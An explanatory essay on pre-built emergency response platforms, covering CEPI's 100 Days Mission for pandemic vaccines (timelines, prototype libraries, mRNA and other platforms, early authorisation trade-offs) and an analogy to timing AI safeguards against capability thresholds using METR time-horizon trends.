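# Pre-built technical platforms for faster emergency response: the 100 Days Mission and AI safeguards

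## Warning time, response time and the 100 Days Mission

A pre-built response platform is a set of designs, facilities, people and agreements that an organisation puts in place before an emergency, so that it only has to adapt them when one comes. The best-known effort to build one is the 100 Days Mission, an international goal of having vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The idea took hold during COVID-19, when scientists produced vaccines in record time but the disease still spread faster than they could stop it. Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the governments that oversee them, now face a similar problem. The abilities of AI systems are growing quickly, some of those abilities could do serious harm, and protection against them takes time to build.

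Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a threat and the moment the harm becomes hard to stop. Response time is the time from that first sign until a working countermeasure is in use. Both clocks start together, and a response arrives in time only if

response time ≤ warning time.

Governments can lengthen the warning time through better disease surveillance, which detects the first sign earlier, and social distancing, which slows the spread. They can shorten the response time by doing some of the work before any sign appears.

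### The critical path

Some tasks in building a countermeasure can run at the same time, while others must wait for earlier ones to finish. The longest chain of tasks that must be done in order is called the critical path, and it sets the total response time. Advance work therefore shortens the response only if it shortens this chain.

Suppose a team needs 2 weeks to design a product, 6 to make a test batch and 20 to test it (the figures are invented). Once the design exists, the team can also start fitting out a factory, which takes 16 weeks. Design, batch and testing take 28 weeks in total, while the factory is ready in week 18, so fitting it out a year early would save nothing. Having the design and batch ready before the warning would save 8 weeks. If the team also recruited trial sites beforehand and so cut testing to 12 weeks, the factory would become the slowest item at 16 weeks, and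 preparing it early would then save time. Preparation shortens the response only when it moves a task on the critical path to before the warning, and each time it does, the tasks on that path can change.

Governments and charities formed the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to fund vaccines against epidemic diseases. Before 2020 it had put over $140 million into vaccines against MERS, a related coronavirus disease, and over $50 million into rapid methods for unknown pathogens. According to CEPI's *The urgency of now*, this funding let it start its first three COVID-19 vaccine programmes on 23 January 2020, twelve days after the virus's genetic sequence came out. The American company Moderna had its own vaccine ready for a first trial 45 days after the sequence came out. The first emergency authorisation, for a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, came 281 days after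 that, so most of the response time came after the design stage.

Other delays came from work that did not require the virus's sequence. The pandemic preparedness partnership's *100 Days Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021) counts 85 days to set up the international body for sharing COVID-19 tools, and another 41 before its vaccine arm launched a purchase fund for poorer countries. These delays probably did not hold up the first authorisation, but they were on the critical path to a first dose in a poor country.

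### How the 100 Days Mission began

CEPI set the goal in March 2021, in a $3.5 billion plan for its next five years. Its benchmark was the 326 days between the release of the SARS-CoV-2 sequence on 11 January 2020 and the first emergency authorisation by a stringent regulator on 2 December. CEPI proposed to cut this to 100 days and listed what that would require, almost all of which has to happen before an outbreak. Developers would have to test vaccines in advance against prototype pathogens (viruses they study in depth so that what they learn carries over to relatives). Regulators would have to know the main vaccine technologies already, and trial protocols and factories would have to be ready.

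In February 2021, the British Prime Minister challenged the G7 to speed up the development of medical tools in a crisis. Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, convened an independent group of experts, the pandemic preparedness partnership, which reported to the G7 summit at Carbis Bay on 12 June. Heads of the major life science companies had already backed the goal, according to the G7 Information Centre's *G7 Discuss 100 Days Mission to Improve Readiness for Future Pandemics* (2021).

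The pandemic preparedness partnership widened CEPI's target to include tests and treatments. It also counted the 100 days from the World Health Organization's declaration of an international emergency, whereas CEPI had counted from the sequence. For COVID-19, the declaration came on 30 January 2020, 19 days after the sequence, and the first vaccine came 307 days after the declaration. The later start makes the partnership's target looser than CEPI's, because a virus spreads between the sequence and the declaration.

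CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* now describes the end point as a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and manufacturing at scale, a stage before the vaccine is in use. CEPI estimated that, if the goal had been met for COVID-19, the first injections would have been given on 8 May 2020, 118 days after the virus's sequence was published.

A perfect 100-day response to COVID-19 would have come much too late to contain the outbreak but early enough to prevent most of the infections that followed. The world had 581 confirmed cases on 23 January 2020, just under 3.8 million by 8 May, and more than 67 million by 8 December, when vaccination really began. Infectious disease modellers at Imperial College London, commissioned by CEPI, estimated that vaccines available by April 2020 could have averted 8.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. This estimate comes from a model and supports the case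 for CEPI's own budget, so it is best taken as a guide to scale. Because "hard to stop" is a matter of degree, the inequality gives a clear answer only for a stated level of harm.

The partnership acknowledged that meeting the goal would take many years of groundwork for some pathogens. It argued that vaccines and antiviral drugs take years to develop, so "waiting until a pandemic threat arises is too late".

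### Thresholds and safeguards in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model's developer or a government has said stronger safeguards are needed. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a dangerous ability from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or security that stops thieves from copying the model.

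Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has drawn one such line at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI). In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the line. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks inside the company. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the rate may or may not have doubled. Outsiders may also learn late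 that the line has been crossed, because the strongest models METR examined were unreleased.

### Why the warning may be short

The most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures task length by timing human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon indicates the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long it works alone.

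METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the time horizons of the best models doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Its estimate for the years since 2023 was 131 days, a little over four months, as the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* noted. METR published another update, with much longer tasks, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months and reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

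Suppose the ability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes 18 months to build. In that time the ability doubles 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 times, so it grows by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. For the safeguard to be ready in time, work on it must start when the ability is at about 1/23 of the threshold. If the threshold were tasks of 40 hours, work would have to begin when the best model could manage tasks of about an hour and three quarters. At that level, the danger would be hard to demonstrate to funders.

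In general the factor is 2^(T/D), where T is the time to build the safeguard and D is the doubling time. This table gives the factor for a few values of T and D; the two-month column is hypothetical.

| Time to build | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 | 23 | 512 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 | 23 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

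Doing work on the critical path in advance shortens a safeguard's remaining build time, which moves it down the table. If the ability doubles every four months, a team that has cut its remaining build time from 18 months to 3 can wait to start the rest until the ability reaches about 60% of the threshold. By then, the team should know far better whether the danger is real.

### Two assumptions in the example

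The calculation assumes a steady trend and a measure that tracks the danger. There is reason to doubt both.

The trend has already shifted once. A planner who trusted the seven-month doubling time would have started the 18-month safeguard when AI capabilities were at a sixth of the threshold. At the four-month pace, capabilities reach the threshold a little over ten months later, so the safeguard arrives nearly eight months late. Forecasters close to the data have also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher judged their own software forecasts "much too conservative" about a month after making them.

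The pace could quicken again if AI is speeding up its own development. 80,000 Hours reported METR's best guess that about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration comes from the company's use of its own AI. That estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam objects that much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

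Naam's larger complaint is about the measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based estimates of task length with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about real research work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, he puts the real task length at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes for Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and he argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging, with *Research acceleration* (2026) reporting 23% success on research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October.

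METR accepts much of the point about messiness. Its tasks are self-contained and software can score them automatically, and METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance drops substantially under holistic scoring. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for the November update, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. How much this matters depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer system is probably close to the benchmark tasks, since an intrusion either works or fails, so the trend may be a fair guide there. For harms that depend on prolonged judgement in the physical world, the trend probably makes the threshold look nearer than it is.

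Even within software, the same proportional increase in time horizon can be much harder at one level than at another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. "Twenty-three times below the threshold" may therefore be a large or a small gap, depending on where the threshold lies.

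Time-horizon measurements also become less reliable as models improve. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in January it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, a shift that large would move the estimated date of crossing a given horizon almost five months earlier or later.

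## How vaccine development could fall from 326 days to 100

CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) sets out the detailed plan for reaching the 100-day goal, drawing on research with the consultancy McKinsey & Company. The researchers plotted the timelines of ten COVID-19 vaccines that regulators had cleared by October 2021 and interviewed 46 people, including 23 from vaccine developers, 12 from international institutions and 8 from regulators. CEPI's experts then agreed on the shortest timeline they thought possible and checked it in repeat interviews.

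This method is better at finding ideas than at forecasting. CEPI acknowledges that the estimates of time saved rest mostly on interviews rather than direct observation of development work. The sample also contains only vaccines that succeeded, so it cannot show whether developers whose vaccines failed took the same shortcuts.

### Where the 326 days went

The ten vaccines took between 326 and 706 days from the publication of the virus's sequence to authorisation by a stringent regulator or an emergency listing by the World Health Organization (WHO). The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was the fastest. Its first volunteer received a dose on 23 April 2020, 103 days after the sequence came out and so already past the 100-day target. Early trials, which check safety and choose a dose, took another 95 days. The large efficacy trial began on 27 July, and that trial and the regulator's review took the last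 128 days.

Even so, the first COVID-19 vaccines took between a fifth and a tenth of the usual time. CEPI catalogued 37 innovations that helped, and many of them saved time by removing delays between tasks. Vaccine development traditionally includes about 12 months of waiting, such as for handovers between teams and committee decisions. COVID-19 developers cut this to less than three weeks. Pfizer had its trial data ready for analysis 22 hours after the last entries, which usually takes three to six weeks.

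Other innovations let tasks overlap. AstraZeneca began making its vaccine at commercial scale in early summer 2020, while mid-stage trials were still running, and would have lost its investment if the vaccine had failed. Research on SARS and MERS, two related coronaviruses, had already shown developers how to stabilise the virus's spike protein so that it provoked a strong immune response.

### What existing practice could achieve

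CEPI estimates that a vaccine would have taken 250 to 300 days if every developer had matched the best performer at every stage. It describes this as a 15–25% improvement on the fastest COVID-19 vaccines, although 300 days is only 8% shorter than 326. CEPI also assumes that developers have worked on a related virus before and that nothing limits the supply of vaccine for trials.

The gains are small because best practice saves little time in the trials. Better enrolment would shorten the late-stage trial, which takes 16 weeks on average, by only about a week. The trial's length depends largely on how fast people catch the disease, how long they take to fall ill and how far apart the doses are. In the best case, testing and review would still take about 31 of the 36 weeks. To reach 100 days, developers and regulators would have to change what they test during the outbreak and when they test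 it.

### What has to exist beforehand

CEPI lists five things the world would need to have in place before an outbreak. One is a set of prototype vaccines that developers can adapt to a new virus from a known family. Another is warm manufacturing, in which factories stay staffed and running so that they can switch to a new vaccine within days.

The plan also needs a global network of trial sites with trained staff, common protocols and volunteer registers. Pfizer's existing partnership with ICON, a company that runs clinical trials, helped it recruit over 44,000 people at 153 sites. A standing network would need enough routine trials between outbreaks to keep its sites open, and CEPI has no settled answer on who would pay for them.

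Early characterisation of the outbreak means finding out quickly how the virus spreads, whom it infects and how many of them it kills. Regulators need this information to judge whether the benefit of a vaccine that has had limited testing outweighs its risk.

The remaining item, early immune markers, is probably the hardest to obtain. These measurements, usually from blood, would indicate within days of an injection whether a vaccine is likely to protect, whereas a full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to observe. Governments can pay for trial sites and factories, but finding these markers depends on discoveries in immunology that nobody can schedule.

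### The 100-day schedule

With all five in place, CEPI allows about five weeks to adapt a prototype and make the first batch, eight weeks to test it and one week for emergency approval. If a prototype for the virus already exists, design could take as little as two days, so manufacturing would take most of the first five weeks. The table compares the main tasks with what COVID-19 developers did.

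| Task | COVID-19 | Best existing practice | 100-day plan | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory work and first batch | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | about 5 weeks | Most design work moves to before the outbreak |
| Early trials for safety and dose | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | none | Data from the prototype replace them |
| Late-stage trial | about 16 weeks | about 15 weeks | about 8 weeks | One dose, with immune response as the main evidence |
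| Filing and review | about 5 weeks | about 3 weeks | about 1 week | Regulators review data as they arrive |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Began during trials | Begins during trials | Begins in the first weeks | Runs in parallel, at financial risk |
| Proof of efficacy | Before authorisation | Before authorisation | After authorisation | Leaves the critical path |

Animal toxicity studies would also no longer add to the timeline. Developers would run them alongside the human trials, or skip them where earlier work on the same technology already covers toxicity.

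Compared with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the plan saves 228 days. About 68 of those come from faster design and production. The other 70 per cent come from testing and review, with about 95 days saved by dropping the early trials and 65 by shortening the late-stage trial and review. Developers would still have to run the early trials, but on a prototype and before any outbreak. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) also lists advancing vaccine libraries to early-stage trials as one of the goal's requirements.

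The schedule has almost no slack, and a single slow step would push it past 100 days. Elsewhere in the study, CEPI gives five to seven weeks for the first batch and one to two weeks for approval, which puts the total at 98 to 119 days.

How quickly a vaccine can be developed also depends on what scientists already know about the virus. CEPI asks whether existing data can replace the early trials, and whether a one-dose trial or evidence from animals can replace the usual late-stage trial. If both the early and late-stage trials can be replaced, a vaccine could take 100 days. If only the late-stage trial can be replaced, it would take 150 to 180 days, and if neither can, 200 to 230. CEPI's example of the 100-day case is a hypothetical "SARS-CoV-3", a close relative of viruses that scientists have studied heavily. Some viruses may resist vaccines altogether, as HIV has so far.

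### First use before proof of efficacy

An efficacy trial compares infections among vaccinated people with infections among people who received a placebo, so it cannot finish until enough participants have fallen ill. In the shortest trial CEPI considers realistic for a one-dose vaccine, enrolment takes one to two weeks, and at least two more pass before researchers start counting infections. Symptoms take at least another week to appear, hospital admissions take two or more, and analysis takes about one. The trial can finish in seven or eight weeks only if infections are plentiful. Detecting an outbreak early can therefore make an efficacy trial harder to complete, because there are few infections to count.

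The plan therefore has regulators authorise first use based on the immune response. Developers would show that the vaccine produces antibodies or other defences at a level that earlier research has linked to protection. If no such link is known for humans, they could compare the human response with one that protected animals, a method called immunobridging. Proof that the vaccine prevents disease would come only after some people had received it.

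Some countries did this in 2020. China authorised emergency use of the Sinopharm vaccine on 22 July, a week after its late-stage trial began and 193 days after the sequence came out. Russia approved Sputnik V on 11 August, nearly four weeks before its late-stage trial started. According to CEPI, such early approvals caused no evident harm. However, the evidence is thin because it covers only a few vaccines against one virus, and a risky practice can succeed several times before it causes harm.

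No stringent regulator followed them, and there were good reasons to wait. An immune marker may fail to predict protection. CEPI concedes that scientists have limited ability to apply findings from one virus to another in the same family, or even between variants. A vaccine can also make the disease worse in people who later catch it, a problem called vaccine-enhanced disease. A trial that measures only immune response could miss this, because few of its volunteers would be exposed to the virus. Small, short trials also miss uncommon side effects. If an early vaccine caused harm or failed to work, people might refuse later ones.

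CEPI proposes that regulators first authorise the vaccine only for the groups at highest risk, and only if the disease is dangerous enough. Large trials would continue, and use would widen as the evidence came in.

In an invented example, a hospital worker has a 10% chance of infection while waiting for efficacy data, and the disease kills 2% of those it infects, so her risk of dying is 1 in 500. A vaccine that halves this risk saves 1 life for every 1,000 people like her, so early use is worthwhile unless the vaccine kills more than 1 in 1,000. A trial with 3,000 vaccinated volunteers has a 95% chance of revealing at least one case of a side effect that common (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). For a young adult with a 1% chance of infection and a fatality rate of 0.01%, the same vaccine would save 1 life in 2 million, and no trial could rule out a harm that rare. It therefore makes sense to vaccinate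 the hospital worker first and wait for more data before offering the vaccine to the young adult.

This answer works well for ordinary side effects but less well for a misleading immune marker, because a vaccine that does not work has no benefit to outweigh its risks, even for the hospital worker. Vaccine-enhanced disease is an even bigger problem, since it would do the most harm to the people most likely to catch the virus. Early use might also slow the collection of better evidence, because people at high risk have little reason to accept a placebo once they can get the vaccine.

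CEPI did not fully assess the trade-off between speed and safety. It says the approach should go ahead only if scientific advances have removed the most serious risks and regulators have changed their procedures to match. Countries may also weigh the same risks differently, which would undermine the idea of a single global timetable.

### How many deaths a 100-day vaccine could have prevented

The estimate of 8.3 million averted deaths comes from *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* by Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024). CEPI commissioned the study, but the researchers report that they designed it freely. They built on the model that Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) used in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* to estimate how many deaths the real vaccination campaign prevented.

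The model divides each country's population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and tracks how vaccination changes those numbers. For each of 180 countries, the researchers used excess deaths (deaths above the normal level) to estimate how transmission changed over time. They left out China because the epidemic began there and its large population would have dominated the results. They then reran the model with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it actually did, and compared deaths up to the end of 2021.

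In the main scenario, every country vaccinates at its historical pace and keeps its historical restrictions. Barnsley and colleagues estimate that a vaccine within 100 days would then have averted 8.33 million deaths, or 57% of the excess deaths in the period. The 95% credible interval of 7.70 to 8.68 million covers uncertainty within the model, but not the chance that governments would have behaved differently. If countries had lifted restrictions sooner because they had vaccines, fewer deaths would have been averted. The table shows the estimates in millions.

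| Scenario | Restrictions as in reality | Restrictions lifted gradually, schools first | Restrictions lifted within two months of reaching a coverage target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in 100 days | 8.33 | 7.12 | 5.76 |
| Vaccine in 100 days, with more manufacturing and stronger health systems | 11.01 | 10.30 | 9.20 |

The lower figures on the right come with shorter restrictions. With faster vaccines alone, the quickest lifting would have spared the average country 70 days of them. The researchers consider the 11.01 million figure unlikely, because countries with that much vaccine would probably have reopened early.

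Two assumptions make the headline figure optimistic. The model uses the efficacy of the real COVID-19 vaccines, which had passed large trials, so it does not account for the possibility that a vaccine authorised on immune response turns out to be weak. It also moves the whole roll-out forward by 232 days, so factories would have had to supply the same number of doses that much sooner. The 100-day plan covers only a first authorisation for high-risk groups, with large-scale production still getting under way.

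The gains would also differ by country income. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the averted deaths, more than half the total, partly because many had vaccinated few people before the Delta variant arrived in 2021. High-income countries account for 1.33 million, since the real campaign had already prevented most vaccine-preventable deaths there. Low-income countries would have gained least, with 0.26 million deaths averted, or 0.41 per 1,000 people compared with 1.32 worldwide. Barnsley and colleagues attribute this to their smaller and younger populations. Their slow roll-outs probably matter too, because starting a slow campaign earlier still leaves most people unvaccinated for a long time.

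More manufacturing and stronger health systems would raise the main estimate of deaths averted by 2.68 million, or about a third. In that scenario, no country runs out of vaccine, and every country vaccinates 40% of its people in the first year. In reality, more than 90 countries had not reached 40% by the end of 2021.

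## Prototype vaccine libraries and platforms such as mRNA

The 100-day plan allows about five weeks to adapt a vaccine and make the first batch. Developers can work that fast only if, when the outbreak starts, they already know which part of the virus the vaccine should target and have a way to manufacture it. They can get the target from a vaccine library, which holds tested vaccine designs and data for many virus families. A platform gives them a manufacturing method they can reuse by changing only one component of the product for each new threat.

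### What scientists learn from a prototype

A vaccine trains the immune system to recognise an antigen, a piece of the pathogen. For many viruses, the best antigen is the surface protein the virus uses to enter cells, because some antibodies that bind to this protein, called neutralising antibodies, block infection.

In many dangerous viruses, this protein stays folded until the virus meets a cell, then snaps into a longer shape that pulls the two together. The antibodies that block infection best usually recognise the folded shape, but the protein tends to snap open by itself when a factory or a vaccinated person's cells make it. Researchers learned how much this matters from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes severe chest infections in babies and older people. In 2013 they worked out the folded shape of the RSV protein and found mutations that kept it folded. The first RSV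 vaccines reached the market in 2023, after more than half a century of failed attempts.

Studying a prototype pathogen gives researchers the structure of its surface protein, the mutations that stabilise that protein, an animal that falls ill much as people do, and laboratory tests that measure immunity. Related viruses share these to different degrees. The parts of the protein that do the mechanical work change slowly, because most mutations there stop it working, so a stabilising mutation in one virus often works in its relatives. The tip that attaches to the cell changes much faster, and antibodies against one virus may do nothing against a related one. Animal models carry over when two viruses enter cells the same way. Researchers bred mice with the human receptor for SARS in 2007 and could use them for COVID-19 because both viruses enter through that receptor. Mice bred for MERS were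 little help because MERS enters through a different one.

*Emerging viral diseases from a vaccinology perspective* (2018), by Barney Graham and Nancy Sullivan of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), proposed doing this work in advance by studying representative viruses from the roughly two dozen families known to infect people. *Prototype Pathogen Approach for Vaccine and Monoclonal Antibody Development* (2022), by Cassetti and colleagues, described how the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases would put the idea into practice. Older programmes had mostly worked from lists of known dangerous pathogens, which cannot include undiscovered viruses.

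CEPI has since also shifted from single pathogens to pathogen families. Mandeep Singh Dhingra, who directs its research programmes, says the new approach prepares at the same time for known threats and for "Disease X", a placeholder name for an unknown pathogen.

### From MERS to a COVID-19 vaccine

Coronaviruses provide the best evidence that the approach works. In 2017 Pallesen and colleagues reported that replacing two neighbouring amino acids with proline, which is unusually rigid, held the MERS spike protein in its folded shape. In mice, the stabilised spike provoked a stronger neutralising response than the natural one.

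When the SARS-CoV-2 sequence came out, scientists at the NIH and Moderna found the matching position in the new spike and made the same two substitutions. The whole protein has 1,273 amino acids. The MERS and SARS-CoV-2 spikes have only about a third of their amino acids in common, but the hinge is in the same place. Moderna designed its vaccine in 36 hours, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). The steps up to the first human dose were:

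| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Sequence of the virus published | – |
| 13 January | Moderna and the NIH settle the vaccine's sequence | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for trials | 25 |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch to the NIH after testing it | 17 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 21 |

Design took only 2 of the 65 days, mainly because of years of earlier work on MERS and other coronaviruses. Without that work, the team would have had to find the stabilising mutations during the outbreak.

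According to the University of Oxford, its team had likewise developed a vaccine against MERS and solved many of the design problems for coronaviruses in advance. However, Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine used the natural spike, without the two prolines, and still protected people. Stabilising the protein probably improves a coronavirus vaccine but isn't essential, perhaps because vaccines against the spike can work without an optimal design.

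### Testing the idea on arenaviruses

Arenaviruses are a family of viruses that spread mostly from rodents to people. The best known is Lassa virus in West Africa. Junín virus, a more distant relative of Lassa in the same family, causes a severe fever in Argentina. According to CEPI, stabilising the Lassa antigen took three months, and doing the same for Junín then took three weeks. The difference of about ten weeks is large relative to a 100-day target. However, this is a single comparison, and some of the gain may come from better design software, which would have helped with any virus.

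CEPI and Oxford are now studying Junín as an exemplar, hoping that what they learn about vaccine design and protection will speed up vaccines for other arenaviruses. The family has two branches, New World viruses such as Junín and Old World viruses such as Lassa, so it is a fair test of how widely findings from one virus apply to others.

Animal results suggest that tests of immunity may be harder to transfer between viruses than vaccine designs. VaccineNation's *An mRNA vaccine offers promise against Lassa virus* describes an experiment comparing a stabilised Lassa antigen with the natural one in guinea pigs. As hoped, the stabilised version produced more antibodies that could bind to the virus. Only some animals in each group made neutralising antibodies, yet all the vaccinated animals survived without severe disease. Something else must have protected the others, perhaps antibodies that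 recruit other immune cells or a direct response by T cells, which kill infected cells. A regulator who relied on neutralising antibodies as the marker of protection would have underrated both vaccines.

Some researchers would rather make one vaccine for a whole virus family. La Jolla Institute for Immunology's *We can help the body fight entire viral families* describes a vaccine that would direct T cells against every arenavirus known to infect people, and possibly against new ones from animals. If it worked, health agencies could use it before anyone had sequenced a new arenavirus. No such vaccine exists yet, and a prototype library is the safer investment because each part is useful even if the others fail.

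### What CEPI puts in its library

Laboratory work on a virus costs much less than human trials, so CEPI studies many viruses lightly and a few in depth. For each virus family, CEPI plans to collect viral sequences, the proteins that attach to cells, and software for designing antigens. For some viruses, researchers will design antigens and store the DNA that encodes them. They will then make the antigens, check their structure and confirm that suitable antibodies bind to them.

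Developers will turn a smaller number of designs into exemplar vaccines, made on a real platform and tested in animals and people. The most advanced level is a prototype vaccine against one virus, with enough animal data and early human trials to support emergency authorisation if that virus causes an outbreak. This level matters most for the 100-day schedule because it supplies the early human data. A stored DNA sequence saves weeks in the laboratory but gives regulators no evidence that the vaccine is safe.

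By the end of 2031, CEPI aims to build this knowledge base across nine families and take four new exemplar vaccines to at least a first human trial. Funding limits how many viruses it can study in depth. CEPI is asking for $2.5 billion for its entire 2027–2031 strategy, according to WHO's *R&D roadmaps for pathogen families to reduce uncertainty about the next pandemic* (2026). For comparison, Gouglas and colleagues (2018) estimated that taking at least one vaccine through mid-stage trials for each of 11 epidemic diseases would cost $2.8 to $3.7 billion.

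### How an mRNA vaccine is made

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that builds proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains instructions for an antigen. The recipient's cells use them to make the antigen for a few days and then break the mRNA down.

Developers start by writing the mRNA sequence. The middle section codes for the antigen, and the sections on either side control how efficiently cells make the antigen and how long the mRNA lasts. Bacteria then make many copies of a DNA version, which serves as a template. In a tank without living cells, an enzyme uses the template to assemble mRNA strands within hours. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech replace one of the four chemical building blocks with a modified version, so that the body does not react to the mRNA as it would to a virus.

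After purifying the mRNA, the manufacturer pushes it through a narrow mixer with four kinds of fat molecules. The fats form tiny particles around the mRNA that protect it and carry it into cells. Workers then filter the liquid, fill the vials and freeze them. Quality tests can take longer than the production itself, partly because a standard sterility test takes 14 days.

To make a vaccine against a different virus, the developer changes only the middle section of the mRNA. Three letters of mRNA code for each amino acid, and the protein encoded by the COVID-19 vaccine has 1,273 amino acids, so that section is 3,819 letters long, plus a stop signal. The new sequence requires a new DNA template, but the enzymes, fats, equipment and most of the tests stay the same. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine contains 30 micrograms of mRNA per adult dose, so a billion doses need only 30 kilograms. The specialised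 fats were harder to obtain during the pandemic.

### What carries over to the next vaccine

CEPI distinguishes between research, manufacturing and regulatory platforms, which save time in different ways. A research platform lets scientists reuse building blocks to design and test candidates quickly. A manufacturing platform is a standard production process that developers can move to other factories. A regulatory platform has already produced a licensed product, so regulators know what evidence to expect. CEPI thinks regulatory platforms save the most time.

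The temperature, mixing speed and purification steps used to make one mRNA vaccine usually work for another with a strand of similar length, because strands carrying different messages behave much the same in a tank. Longer strands are more fragile. Safety data carry over to the extent that side effects come from the parts that stay the same. Developers can build on earlier toxicity studies of the fats, and regulators know how often to expect fever and a sore arm. Regulators also know to look for heart inflammation, a rare side effect of the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines that mostly affects young men. Scientists are still unsure how much of that risk comes from the platform and how much from the spike protein, so nobody can say whether the next vaccine will share it.

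Regulators have reused evidence this way for influenza for decades, approving each year's new strains without a new efficacy trial. They did something similar for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, whose Omicron update took nine weeks from strain change to approval, according to CEPI. US regulators relied on animal data for the new version and human data from a vaccine against an earlier Omicron strain. This was easier than approving a vaccine against a new virus, since the original vaccine had already prevented disease in large trials.

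CEPI says most national regulators have no clear framework for using earlier evidence about a platform when they review a vaccine for a new virus, and that the same regulator may ask for different data from one review to the next. The US regulator published draft guidance on a formal platform designation in May 2024. CEPI wants common policies in place by 2031, because switching a factory to a new vaccine in days would help little if regulators treated every product as new.

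### Viral vectors and protein vaccines

A viral vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to carry the antigen's gene into cells. Oxford's vector, ChAdOx1, is a chimpanzee cold virus altered so that it cannot multiply in people. A protein vaccine contains the antigen itself, made in a factory, and usually an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune response. The table compares a COVID-19 vaccine of each type with Moderna's vaccine.

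| | mRNA (Moderna) | Viral vector (Oxford-AstraZeneca) | Protein (Novavax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes for a new virus | The coding section of the mRNA | The gene inside the vector | The gene and the cells that make the protein |
| First volunteer dosed in 2020 | 16 March | 23 April | Late May |
| First authorisation | December 2020 | December 2020 | November 2021 |
| Storage | Freezer at about −20 °C, then a month in a refrigerator | Refrigerator for six months | Refrigerator |
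| What limits production | Specialised fats and freezing | Growing the vector in living cells | Finding cells that make the protein well, then purifying it |

mRNA has the simplest production process, but it was not always the fastest to reach people. Pfizer and BioNTech's first volunteer received a dose on the same day as Oxford's. A developer that keeps a vector platform in use can also move quickly. The Serum Institute of India, which manufactures Oxford's vaccines, made ChAdOx1 doses for a Rift Valley fever outbreak in 2025 in 16 days, according to CEPI.

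In a small outbreak where electricity is unreliable, a vaccine that keeps in a refrigerator may reach more people than one that arrives a month earlier but needs a freezer. People can become immune to the carrier virus in a vector vaccine, which may weaken a later vaccine that uses the same virus. Protein vaccines took the longest for COVID-19, but they have a long safety record and may appeal to people who distrust newer methods. CEPI concludes that no single platform is likely to suit every outbreak. It supports more than 30 early-stage candidates and aims to bring at least three more technologies through a first human trial by 2031.

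### Which virus families the library covers

WHO ranks 11 virus families as high risk. CEPI plans to cover nine families, which it says is about three quarters of the highest-risk group. That fraction fits a group of twelve better than one of eleven, so CEPI may be counting slightly differently. Its strategy leaves out Orthomyxoviridae (influenza), Flaviviridae (including Zika and dengue) and Picornaviridae (including polio). CEPI says more money would allow it to add some of them, with influenza and the flaviviruses the strongest candidates.

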